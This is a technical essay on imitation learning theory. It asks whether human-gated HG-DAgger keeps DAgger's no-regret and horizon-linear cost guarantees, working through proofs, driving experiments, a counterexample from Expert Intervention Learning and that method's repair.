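# Does human-gated imitation learning keep DAgger's guarantees?

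## What DAgger guarantees and what the proof needs

Imitation learning trains a controller, such as one that steers a car or moves a robot arm, to copy an expert. The expert is usually a person but can also be a slow, accurate planning program. The approach suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily write down as rules. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), its best-known interactive algorithm, the learner acts, the expert labels each moment with the action they would have taken, and the learner retrains on those labels. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the algorithm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and proved that the learner's mistakes do not compound over a long task. Labeling every moment is hard work for a person, so in variants such as HG-DAgger the human takes over at will and supplies labels only while in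 control. Whether the proof still holds after that change depends on its assumptions.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

A task lasts T steps, where T is the horizon. At each step the controller observes a state s, picks an action a and incurs a cost between 0 and 1, and the action influences the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The expert's policy is π_E and the learner's is π. J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under π, which lies between 0 and T. The state distribution d_π is how often each state occurs when π is in control, averaged over the T steps.

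In many applications the learner has access to the expert's actions but not the cost, so it minimises an imitation loss ℓ(s, π), which measures how far π departs from the expert in state s. The simplest version is 1 when π and the expert pick different actions and 0 when they agree. The theorems also hold for smoother losses, as long as they are never smaller than this one.

Behaviour cloning, the obvious method, records the expert doing the task, then uses ordinary supervised learning to find the policy with the lowest average loss on the recorded states, that is, on d_{π_E}. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) shows how this fails in a driving game, where a linear predictor learns to turn screen images into steering angles. Its error is about as low on held-out images as on the training images, but it still drives off the road, however much data it gets. At some point it steers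 slightly wrong, the car leaves the middle of the road, and the next image is of a kind that hardly occurs in the recordings. Another error is now more likely, and the car drifts further. This difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it meets when it acts alone is called covariate shift.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse version. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so a learner that sees its own previous action can predict the expert very well by repeating it, but if the learner brakes by mistake, it will keep braking.

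Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. If π has average loss ε on the expert's states, then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of the T steps along the expert's path, with total probability at most Tε. The other arises because the recordings don't constrain what the learner does after that mistake, so it may incur the full cost of 1 at every remaining step.

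The bound is tight up to a constant. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If every slip flips the output and the output stays wrong until another slip flips it back, the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this gives 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 for independent errors at the same rate.

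In the original theorem, ε is an average over the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem with ε averaged over the learner's own states. Their version is true but is a different result that no longer involves covariate shift.

### DAgger, round by round

DAgger deals with the shift by training on the states that the learner itself visits. In round 1 the expert performs the task and the learner fits a policy to the recording, as in behaviour cloning. In round 2 this policy runs the task, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action they would have taken, whether or not anyone carries that action out. If a car drifts towards the verge, for example, the expert labels the pictures of the verge. The learner then trains a fresh policy on the old and new data combined, and that policy runs round 3. After N rounds the user keeps whichever policy did best on validation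 runs.

Early policies are poor and can waste a round by getting stuck in states no competent policy would reach, so the algorithm optionally lets the expert share control. At each step of round i, the expert acts with probability β_i, and the learner acts otherwise. Setting β_1 = 1 and every later β_i to zero gives the plain version described above. Another choice is a decaying schedule such as β_i = 0.5^(i−1). The average of the β_i over the rounds must tend to zero. The random draw does not depend on the state, and the expert labels every state visited, whoever is in control.

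Sharing has a price in the analysis, because the dataset now holds states from a mixture of expert and learner. The learner keeps control for a whole run with probability (1 − β_i)^T, and from this Ross and colleagues derive that the mixture's state distribution differs from the learner's by at most 2Tβ_i. That is informative only when β_i is below 1/T. Over N rounds the discrepancy adds

(2ℓ_max/N) · [n_β + T · Σ_{i>n_β} β_i]

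to the guaranteed loss, where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss and n_β is the last round with β_i above 1/T. With T = 100, ℓ_max = 1 and β_i halving each round, this comes to about 17/N. So it does vanish, but after 20 rounds it still stands at 0.86, for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments, and DAgger did far better than such arithmetic would suggest. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a human supplied the steering labels, about 1,000 per lap, with one lap per round. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because good laps are much alike and contain no recoveries. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching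 them and so never demonstrated how to get free. With the halving schedule, Mario travelled slightly farther than with the plain version, averaging 3,030 units per stage against 2,980, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. DAgger learned markedly more slowly with a schedule that kept the expert involved for longer, β_i = 0.9^(i−1).

### The proof in three steps

The proof treats the rounds as a repeated game. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i and only then finds out that round's loss function, ℓ_i(π), which is the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states visited in round i. The function scores any policy on those states, including policies that would never have gone there. Let Π be the class of policies the learner can represent, for instance all linear controllers. After N rounds, some policy in Π would have had the lowest average loss across all the rounds. That lowest value is the best-in-hindsight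 loss:

ε_N = min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π).

Average regret is the amount by which the learner did worse than this:

γ_N = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) − ε_N.

A learning procedure is no-regret if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows, for any sequence of losses. In each round, Follow-the-Leader plays the policy with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. Retraining on the aggregated dataset selects that same policy, so DAgger is Follow-the-Leader applied to imitation.

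Without shared control, the states in round i are the ones π_i visits on its own, so ℓ_i(π_i) is the loss of π_i on its own state distribution. Behaviour cloning leaves this loss uncontrolled.

*Step 1.* The smallest of N numbers is no larger than their average, so the best policy in the sequence has a loss of at most (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) on the states it visits.

*Step 2.* By the definition of regret, that average equals ε_N + γ_N.

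*Step 3.* Follow-the-Leader drives γ_N to zero when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that each one curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give a compact argument. Total regret equals a sum over rounds, where the term for round i is the gap between π_i and its successor π_{i+1} on the first i losses combined. Since π_i already minimised the first i − 1 of them, only the newest loss can open up a gap. The combined loss also gets more sharply curved with every round, so one more term moves its minimum less and less. If α is the minimum curvature of each loss and G the steepest slope, the gap in round i is at most G²/(2αi). Adding these up gives

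γ_N ≤ (G²/2α) · (ln N + 1)/N.

So for at least one policy in the sequence, the loss on the states it visits is at most ε_N plus a term that shrinks almost as fast as 1/N. Shared control adds the mixing penalty to this bound.

Turning this into a statement about task cost requires one more idea, recoverability, which limits how much a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterward. Formally, this limit u is an upper bound on Q(s, a) − Q(s, π_E(s)) over all actions and all states the learner reaches, where Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the run. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a version that also covers continuous actions, in which the extra cost is at most a constant times the size of the deviation from the expert's action.

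Consider a run that the expert controls throughout, then a run in which the learner takes the first step and the expert the rest, then one in which the learner takes the first two steps, and so on until the learner controls all T. Neighbouring runs differ in a single action. If learner and expert agree on it, the expected cost is unchanged, and if they disagree it rises by at most u. The state in which that action falls is one the learner reached by its own choices, so the average chance of disagreement over the T steps is no more than the learner's loss on d_π. Adding up the T differences gives J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε, with ε now measured on the learner's own states. Insert the result of the three steps and, for the best policy π̂ in the sequence,

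J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

After a number of rounds proportional to uT, up to logarithmic factors, the regret adds at most a constant, and the bound becomes J(π_E) + uTε_N + O(1). Ross and colleagues state the bound in this form.

That version assumes the learner knows each round's loss exactly, which would take infinitely many runs. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in the theorem rises to the order of u²T², which is 40,000 for T = 100 and u = 2. The guarantee also applies only to some policy in the sequence, or to one drawn at random from the sequence before each run, and does not cover the last policy. Bagnell reports that the last policy is often good enough in practice, but Cheng and Boots construct a case in which the policies get steadily worse.

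### Ten units against 0.2

With T = 100, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 2, the bound for behaviour cloning allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10 units, where the maximum for a run is 100. The bound for DAgger, once regret has faded, allows 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 units. The ratio between the two bounds is T/u, here 50, and it grows as the task gets longer.

This comparison somewhat favours DAgger. It uses 0.001 for both losses, but cloning's loss is measured on the expert's states, while DAgger's loss, ε_N, is measured on all the states that a series of half-trained policies visited. Those states are harder to fit. If ε_N were 0.05 instead, DAgger's bound would also be 10. Cloning's bound of 10 is also a worst case. Spencer and colleagues prove that if the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, cloning does at most TCuε worse than the expert, which is 1 unit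 for C = 5. Later analyses revise the comparison further in cloning's favour.

The theory contains two separate guarantees. The first is that some policy in the sequence has low imitation loss on the states it visits itself. The second is that cost grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. The first guarantee doesn't require recoverability, and it can hold even when the policy fails badly at the task. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car learning to drive along a cliff. Driving off the edge may make the expert very easy to imitate, because the expert's label is then always "straight ahead". If the car disagrees with the expert once and agrees for the remaining 99 steps, its imitation loss is only 0.01.

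### What has to be true

At the cliff, the expert cannot recover from a mistake. One wrong action ruins nearly the whole run, so u is close to T, and uTε is no better than T²ε. Ross and colleagues note that the improvement over cloning depends on u being constant or growing more slowly than T. This condition holds when the expert can get back to normal within a few steps of any mistake. An expert can easily correct a car that has drifted half a metre in its lane, but can't recover after a robot has dropped a glass.

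DAgger penalises all disagreements with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell therefore proposed AggreVaTe, a related algorithm in which the learner minimises the expected cost of taking an action and then letting the expert continue. This helps with the cliff, but another weakness remains.

That weakness is ε_N, the loss of the best policy in the class on the states the run produces. The proof shows that regret vanishes, but regret only measures how much worse the learner does than that best policy. If every policy in the class fits the labels badly, a no-regret learner will also fit them badly, and the theorem will still hold. According to Bagnell, either the supervised problem becomes too hard over the rounds to solve to within error ε, or the run produces a policy that matches the teacher with roughly Tε mistakes. Ross and colleagues bound ε_N by assuming that for any distribution of states,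 some policy in the class achieves loss ε. Li and Zhang object that ε_N depends on which states the run produces and is hard to control without extra assumptions.

They give an example about learning to ski. The expert takes a fast route, and the learner's class contains two policies. One turns off at the start onto an easy slope, for a total cost of 1. The other copies the expert's first move and then cannot keep up, for a total cost of T − 1, or 99 when T = 100. The second policy always has the lower imitation loss, since it agrees with the expert at the top of the hill and the two policies act alike everywhere else. Every no-regret sequence therefore settles on it. The cost bound still holds because u is as large as 99 here.

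A policy class can even contain a perfect policy and still have a large ε_N. Cheng and Boots show this with a two-step problem for AggreVaTe. The state starts at 0, the first action a moves it to 10a, and the cost is the squared gap between the second action and the new state. The expert always plays the current state. Each learner policy plays one fixed number x at both steps, so x = 0 has zero cost. But if training starts at x = 1, retraining produces 10, then 55, then 220. If the class caps x at 100, the sequence reaches 100 and stays there. Average regret then goes to zero, because 100 is the best available number on the states around 1,000 that the learner keeps visiting, but ε_N, the best-in-hindsight loss, remains very large.

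The guarantee is much stronger when the policy class contains the expert's own policy. Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) prove in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* that the total regret of Follow-the-Leader then stays below a constant however many rounds it runs, provided each retraining finds the exact minimum and the loss has a unique minimiser. The best-in-hindsight loss is also zero. Their result does not require losses that are convex in the policy's parameters, which is useful because the losses of neural networks are not. When the class does not contain the expert's policy, the strong convexity in step 3 matters. Lavington and colleagues build a small grid world with noisy expert feedback in which Follow-the-Leader swings back and forth between policies and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding a penalty for large changes of policy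 damps the swings.

The remaining assumption is that the expert labels every state visited in round i, which DAgger ensures by construction. The loss ℓ_i is an average over all these states, so Step 1 can equate ℓ_i(π_i) with the learner's loss on its own distribution. Follow-the-Leader minimises the sum of these same losses. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, explain why people dislike providing such labels. The expert has to keep proposing actions that the car does not carry out, gets no feel for their consequences, and responds late and then over-corrects.

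If the expert labels only some of the states the learner visits, retraining may still achieve vanishing regret, but only on the loss over the labelled states. If the labels cover a tenth of the visited states and the learner fits them perfectly, its loss over all visited states could still be as high as 0.9. With T = 100 and u = 2, the cost bound then allows 180 units of extra cost, even though a run's total cost cannot exceed 100.

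## HG-DAgger: labels only from the states where the human took over

HG-DAgger deliberately leaves many of the learner's states unlabelled in exchange for better labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed it on the assumption that people give better labels when they have control for uninterrupted stretches.

### Why people label badly when they are not in control

An early physical robot trained with DAgger was a small quadrotor that had to fly between trees. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had a pilot indicate the right commands on a joystick while the drone followed its own policy. The pilot could easily tell left from right, but reacted late and indicated turns that went too far, as already described for driving. To get better labels, the team added a line to the video that slid sideways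 with the joystick, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured how far such labels differ from the commands people give when driving. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. They first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added data in two ways. One was to give 40 more demonstrations with the controller. The other was to watch half-speed video of 40 attempts by the learner and mark with a mouse what the robot should have done. Policies trained only on controller demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of test runs, and those trained partly on mouse labels in about 40%. Five of the students then drove the arm and tried to reproduce their own commands through the labelling interface.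 The correlation between their labels and their original commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation.

The gap in success rates has more than one possible cause, because the learner's failed attempts also lead to positions that need harder manoeuvres, such as backing up. The correlations are cleaner evidence, since they compare the same person's commands on the same runs. *RoboCopilot* (2025), which presents a system for two-armed robots, describes retroactive labelling as especially difficult in manipulation and uses HG-DAgger's method of collecting data.

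DAgger's option of sharing control by coin toss doesn't solve the problem. With β between 0 and 1, the person's commands take effect at some steps and not at others, which feels like a lag in the steering. Kelly and colleagues point to aircraft pilots, who tend to overcorrect when they sense that an automatic system is reducing their authority. Switching between two stable controllers can also make the system unstable. A larger β gives the human more authority, but at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning again. Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to pick a good value in advance.

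### The gate and the data

In HG-DAgger the human decides who is in control. They watch the learner, take over when it enters a state that looks unsafe, steer back to safety and hand control back. Kelly and colleagues formalise this with a permitted set P, which contains the states the human judges to be safe. The gate is

g(s) = 1 if s lies outside P, and g(s) = 0 if s lies inside P,

and the mixture policy in round i is

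π_b(s) = g(s) · π_E(s) + (1 − g(s)) · π_i(o).

Because g is always 0 or 1, either the human or the learner has complete control at each step. The human acts on the full state s, while the learner acts on an observation o = O(s), such as its sensor readings.

The data from round i are

D_i = {(O(s), π_E(s)) : π_b visited s in round i and g(s) = 1}.

Each training example pairs the observation the learner would have received with the action the human took. The algorithm adds no examples from steps when the learner was in control. It then aggregates the data and retrains the learner as DAgger does.

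The dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations, with the human in control throughout. Behaviour cloning on these produces the first policy, so the first runs aren't wasted on an untrained learner. The demonstrations also supply most of the labels for normal operation, while the takeovers show how to get back to the usual path. After the last round the algorithm returns the newest policy, although DAgger's theorem applies only to some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the newest.

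HG-DAgger also records how uncertain the learner was at each takeover. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs differ. The average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers becomes a threshold for predicting where the finished policy is unsafe. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above the threshold as when it started from states below it. Training does not use the threshold and depends on the human alone for safety. Kelly and colleagues therefore advise against the method for tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

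The data rule is still in use. In *Meituan-Robotics-0*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it to train two-armed desktop robots. They keep only the samples with g = 1 from successful episodes and add them to the demonstrations. Their operators also step in when the robot stalls or makes an error, so their permitted set is narrower than the set of safe states. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger, used to prepare a policy that fleets of up to 96 robots then improved from their own runs.

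### The 2018 driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a random lane. The learner had to weave between them without leaving the road. It observed seven numbers: its position across the road, its heading, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

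Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human labels. Each then went through five rounds of training, with about 2,000 new labels in each round. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because by then the learner could mostly avoid unsafe states without help. For DAgger, β started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round.

In simulation, on eight fixed obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, measured by collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that as β fell and the human's commands took effect less often, the driver began to feel the lag and gave worse labels. They report no measurement of label quality to test this. Harder states could also explain the instability, since a falling β gives a half-trained learner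 more time in control.

The comparison makes HG-DAgger look somewhat better than it is. The learning curves count labels, but HG-DAgger also requires the human to supervise stretches of driving that yield none. The β schedule also made DAgger awkward for a human driver. Even in the fifth round, the human's commands took effect on a random 44% (0.85⁵) of the steps. A slowly decaying schedule had also held DAgger back in the *Super Mario Bros.* experiment by Ross and colleagues.

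The researchers then tested a real car on a simulated road with simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car, while a second person, who could see the simulated road, had a separate steering wheel and pedals, and took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. On five fixed layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures. The DAgger policy had one collision and one departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. HG-DAgger's steering was also the closest to the human's, 21% closer than DAgger's on a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs.

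Judging from the published rates, the DAgger and cloned policies drove about a kilometre each. If collisions happen independently at an average of one per kilometre, a car has a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without one, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be luck. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of vehicle data limits the statistical significance, and they offer the result mainly as a reason for further tests.

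### States from the mixture policy

Kelly and colleagues prove no regret or performance bound for HG-DAgger. DAgger's proof doesn't apply either, for three separate reasons: the training states come from the mixture policy, labels are missing wherever the learner was in control, and the human sees more than the learner does.

The proof requires each policy's loss on the states it visits when it acts alone. DAgger with shared control also collects states from a mixture of human and learner actions, but its coin tosses don't depend on the state, and the user can lower β_i to zero on a schedule. In HG-DAgger, the amount of human control depends on where the learner goes. Let p_i be the probability that the human takes over at least once during a run in round i. Until the first takeover, the run is the same as if the learner were acting alone, so the state distributions with and without the human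 differ by at most 2p_i in L1 distance. DAgger's corresponding bound is 2Tβ_i. If T = 100 and the learner has a 2% chance of leaving the permitted set at each step, then p_i = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87 and the bound is about 1.73. This is almost uninformative, because the distance can never exceed 2.

Nobody can set p_i to zero in advance. It falls only if the learner gets better at staying inside P, so a guarantee would require proving that the learner improves in this way.

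Takeovers also cut short the learner's worst mistakes. When a car drifts onto the verge, the human takes over and supplies labels for the verge, but the car never reaches the ditch. The finished policy has no human to take over, so if it fails to recover from the verge, it will enter states that no training run visited.

### No labels while the learner is in control

If p_i does fall, the states in each round become more like those the learner would visit on its own, but the human provides fewer new labels, because labels come only from takeovers. In DAgger, the expert labels every state even when β is zero. A round without takeovers is encouraging because the human found every state acceptable, but it doesn't measure the imitation loss.

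Retraining lowers the loss only on labelled states, and how well that loss predicts the loss on other states depends on which states have labels. If the human labelled a random tenth of the states, that tenth would represent the rest, and more runs would make up for the missing labels. The human instead labels states that look dangerous, and a low loss on those is weak evidence of a low loss in ordinary driving. Well inside P, the learner has little to copy besides the initial demonstrations. These come from the expert's own path, so in that region the learner is still a cloned policy, exposed to covariate shift until it drifts far enough for the human to step in. Spencer and colleagues prove that a learner can mimic the recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

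In the 2012 drone study by Ross and colleagues, the pilot could also take over to prevent a crash, but they trained on labels for states that the learner visited while it was in control, within a region the pilot considered safe. They state that DAgger's guarantees still hold if the learner can learn a policy that stays inside that region. HG-DAgger collects no labels for the states that the learner visits while it is in control.

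Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that intervention methods usually ignore the unlabelled steps, although a decision not to step in is also feedback on the learner's action. This feedback is ambiguous because the human may agree with the action, put up with it, or be slow to react. The gate g(s) also assumes that takeovers depend only on the current state, whereas *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that people tend to take over after progress has stalled.

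### A human who sees more than the learner

DAgger can work with an expert that has better information than the learner, as the planner in *Super Mario Bros.* did, but the learner may then be unable to match the expert in every state. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state formally in *RAIL* that if two states give the learner the same observation and the expert acts differently in them, no learner can match the expert in both. Whenever such pairs occur with positive probability, the lowest achievable imitation loss is above zero.

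With full labels, this error is included in ε_N, the loss of the best policy in hindsight, and the bound still holds. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) gives a DAgger-style bound for such an expert, with an extra term for the gap between the expert and the best policy available to the learner. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that a student who imitates a better-informed teacher learns an average of the teacher's policy over the information the student lacks.

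Under HG-DAgger the conflict may never appear in the data, because the human may label only one of the two states. Suppose a learner observes its car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, but not that vehicle's speed. The distance is 20 metres. In 95 of every 100 such encounters, the vehicle ahead is travelling at the same speed as the learner's car, and the human lets the learner carry on. In the other five it is standing still, so the human takes over and brakes hard. The takeovers produce five labels for this observation, all "brake hard". A learner that always brakes hard here fits them with zero loss, but when it drives without the human, it makes an emergency stop in all 100 encounters and disagrees with the human in 95.

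DAgger would collect 95 labels for "keep going" and five for "brake hard". A learner that picks the most common label would always keep going. The car would be hardly any safer, since it would drive into five stationary vehicles, but the user could tell from the loss of 0.05 that the observation is missing some information.

The initial demonstrations can delay the problem for HG-DAgger. Suppose they contain 100 of these encounters in the same proportions, and each training round brings another 100. Every round then adds five "brake hard" labels and no "keep going" labels. After 18 rounds there are 95 of each, and after the 19th the learner starts to brake for moving traffic. If the human tolerates the needless stops instead of taking over, HG-DAgger collects no labels to correct them.

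*From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) recommends checking for such conflicts by searching the data for nearly identical observations with different expert actions. In this example, the search finds the conflict only if it covers the demonstrations as well as the takeovers. The paper also suggests giving the learner a history of observations, which helps only if the hidden difference affects those observations. Here it does, because two successive distance readings show whether the gap is closing. The 2018 experiment provides little evidence about this danger because the obstacles never moved and the learner's seven numbers described most of what mattered for steering.

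## Expert Intervention Learning: a counterexample and a repair

Kelly and colleagues proved no bound for HG-DAgger, but one part of DAgger's proof carries over. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on takeovers alone is still no-regret, but only for the loss on states where the human was in control. It also proposes a repaired algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). The extended version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer and colleagues, 2021), gives the proofs and a counterexample.

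### No regret on the human's states

Expert Intervention Learning assumes that the human considers some region G of state-action pairs good enough. While the learner stays in G, the human leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves G, they take over and steer it back. The analysis ends the learner's run at the takeover, which separates two state distributions. The distribution d_π covers the states the learner visits up to that point, and the intervention distribution d^I_π covers the states the human then visits while recovering.

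HG-DAgger trains only on the intervention distribution. Let ℓ_C be the loss for failing to copy the human's action there. By Corollary 2 of the paper, at least one policy π̂ in the training sequence satisfies

E_{s ~ d^I_π̂}[ℓ_C(s, π̂)] ≤ ε^I_N + γ^I_N,

where ε^I_N is the loss of the best policy in hindsight on the intervention states and γ^I_N is the average regret on them.

The proof is the same as DAgger's except for the state distribution. It still works because Follow-the-Leader drives regret to zero for any sequence of strongly convex losses, regardless of where the states come from. A round without takeovers adds no labels and has zero loss for every policy, so it adds no regret.

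The step from imitation loss to task cost does not carry over. It requires a bound on the chance of disagreement in states the learner reached by its own choices, but Corollary 2 bounds it only in states the human drove through.

### A learner that copies every correction and still needs them all

In the counterexample, the learner starts at s0 and can go left or right. Going right leads to s2, and that branch earns +100 with no further choices. Going left leads to s1, where the learner chooses again between left, which earns −10, and right, which earns −50. All other moves earn nothing. The human considers a state good enough if its value is at least −9.

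Spencer and colleagues call these numbers costs, but the example works only if they are rewards. If they were costs, −50 would be better than −10 and the expert would go right at s1, but in the example the expert goes left. With rewards, the best possible return from s1 is −10, just under the threshold, so the human takes over as soon as the learner reaches s1. The best possible return from s0 is +100, so the human doesn't interfere there.

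Suppose the first policy goes left at s0. The human takes over at s1 and goes left, so the dataset holds one label, "left at s1". After retraining, the policy goes left at s1. The dataset has no label for s0, so retraining doesn't change the policy's choice there, and the next round is the same. After 1,000 rounds, the dataset holds 1,000 copies of one label. The learner fits them all and has zero regret, but the human has taken over 1,000 times.

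Spencer and colleagues score all four possible policies, with a penalty of 1 for each bad state and each wrongly copied action. The last column gives each policy's score with no human present.

| Choice at s0 | Choice at s1 | Loss for leaving the good region | Loss on the human's corrections | Return alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| left | right | 2 | 1 | −50 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 | +100 |
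| right | right | 0 | 0 | +100 |

HG-DAgger minimises only the loss on corrections, which rules out just the second policy. This loss does not distinguish a policy that earns −10 from one that earns +100. The last policy would choose a different action from the human at s1, but it never reaches s1, so it never receives a correction.

DAgger would solve this problem with its first label at s0. Under HG-DAgger, a learner that generalises between states may do worse than one that guesses, because every label it has received is "left".

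The failure also depends on what the human reacts to. If the human could see that the learner was about to go left at s0 and stepped in before it moved, the dataset would gain the label "right at s0" and the takeovers would stop. Some shared-control methods check each action before it is executed. But a person watching a car or a robot arm usually sees only the result of an action.

### What demonstrations can and cannot fix

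HG-DAgger starts from demonstrations, and even one demonstration would contain the label "right at s0". The tabular learner would then go right in every run. So the counterexample applies to training on takeovers alone, but not to the full algorithm that Kelly and colleagues published.

For the failure to recur in the full algorithm, some later state has to play the part of s0. This requires four conditions:

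- The learner reaches the state, but the demonstrations almost never do.
- The human finds the state acceptable and does not take over there.
- The human does not pass through it while recovering from somewhere worse.
- The learner's guess there, generalised from other states, is wrong and leads to a takeover.

Kelly and colleagues expected the takeovers to teach the learner to stabilise itself around the demonstrated paths. But acceptable states off those paths get labels only if the human happens to drive through them on the way back.

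Suppose the demonstrations stay within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre and the human takes over at one metre. The data then contain no label for a car 50 centimetres right of centre and drifting further right. The human's recovery passes through the same position, but with the car pointing left, and by then the human may already be steering right to straighten up. A learner that gives too little weight to the car's heading will also steer right when the car is drifting right, taking it further from the centre.

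Suppose the cloned policy makes an error on 0.1% of steps along the expert's path, and every error leads to a takeover. The human then has to step in during 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. If further takeovers only improve the recoveries, these rates stay the same, however well the learner copies them. More demonstrations would lower the error rate, as in behaviour cloning, but the takeovers don't provide them.

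The damage depends on how much reward the learner loses in each excursion. If it loses little, a learner that copies the recovery will repeatedly drift out and swerve back, which is unpleasant but may be safe. In the counterexample the loss is large, since even the expert can get only −10 from s1. The failure is not inevitable, since the learner in the 2018 driving experiment did get better at avoiding takeovers.

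### Does the regret bound stay the same?

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) appears to contradict this result. Before introducing its own method, which treats each takeover as a penalty, the paper states that HG-DAgger's use of takeovers instead of relabelling changes the state distribution but leaves the essential idea and the regret bound the same. It doesn't prove this, and whether it is true depends on what "regret" means.

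Luo and colleagues are right if regret means the gap between the learner's average training loss and that of the best policy in hindsight, as Corollary 2 proves. But they seem to mean the gap in performance between the learner and the expert, because the same passage describes behaviour cloning's regret as quadratic in the horizon, which is a fact about performance. The counterexample shows that they are wrong in that sense. The loss and the regret on intervention states are both zero there, so a bound of DAgger's form would allow no performance gap, yet the learner earns 110 less than the expert.

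They later derive a bound for DAgger-like methods, but it doesn't settle whether HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's guarantees. Under the bound, the learned policy's gap to the optimal policy is at most the expert's gap plus δε/(1 − γ), where δ is the difference in value that prompts the expert to step in and ε is the rate at which the learned policy disagrees with the expert on the learned policy's own states. HG-DAgger neither measures nor minimises ε. In the counterexample, the policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert at one of its two decisions, so ε is 0.5 while HG-DAgger's training loss is 0. The bound also assumes a policy that already avoids takeovers as well as any policy can, and HG-DAgger may never find one.

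Luo and colleagues describe the same failure informally in their introduction. They note that if a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, it is better for the car to learn to avoid such situations than to learn to slam on the brakes.

### Learning from the human's silence

EIL also learns from the steps where the human did not intervene. The learner keeps a score Q(s, a) for each state and action, and takes the action with the lowest score. The score only has to rank actions and fall on the correct side of a threshold B, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. It does not forecast future cost.

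After each run, the algorithm sorts the steps into three groups. Each group constrains the score through a hinge loss that is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation.

| Steps | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough: the learner's steps, except the last few before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad: the learner's last few steps before a takeover and, optionally, the human's first few after it | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
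| Copy the expert: all the human's steps | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Σ_{a′} max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

A step can belong to two groups. Just after a takeover, for example, the car may be in a bad position even though the human is taking the best available action. Every action then scores above B, and the human's action scores lowest.

The losses for good and bad steps together form the bounds loss, ℓ_B, and the loss for copying the expert is ℓ_C. The learner minimises ℓ_B + λℓ_C over all the data so far, where λ sets the balance between the two. HG-DAgger is the same method without ℓ_B.

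If the learner trains on the bounds loss alone, Corollary 1 guarantees that some policy in the sequence has a bounds loss of at most ε^B_N + γ^B_N on the steps it takes itself. The two terms are again the best loss in hindsight and the average regret. An emergency stop button provides enough feedback, so the human doesn't need to demonstrate anything. Corollary 3 gives the same kind of bound for the combined loss, with ℓ_B measured on the learner's steps and ℓ_C on the human's.

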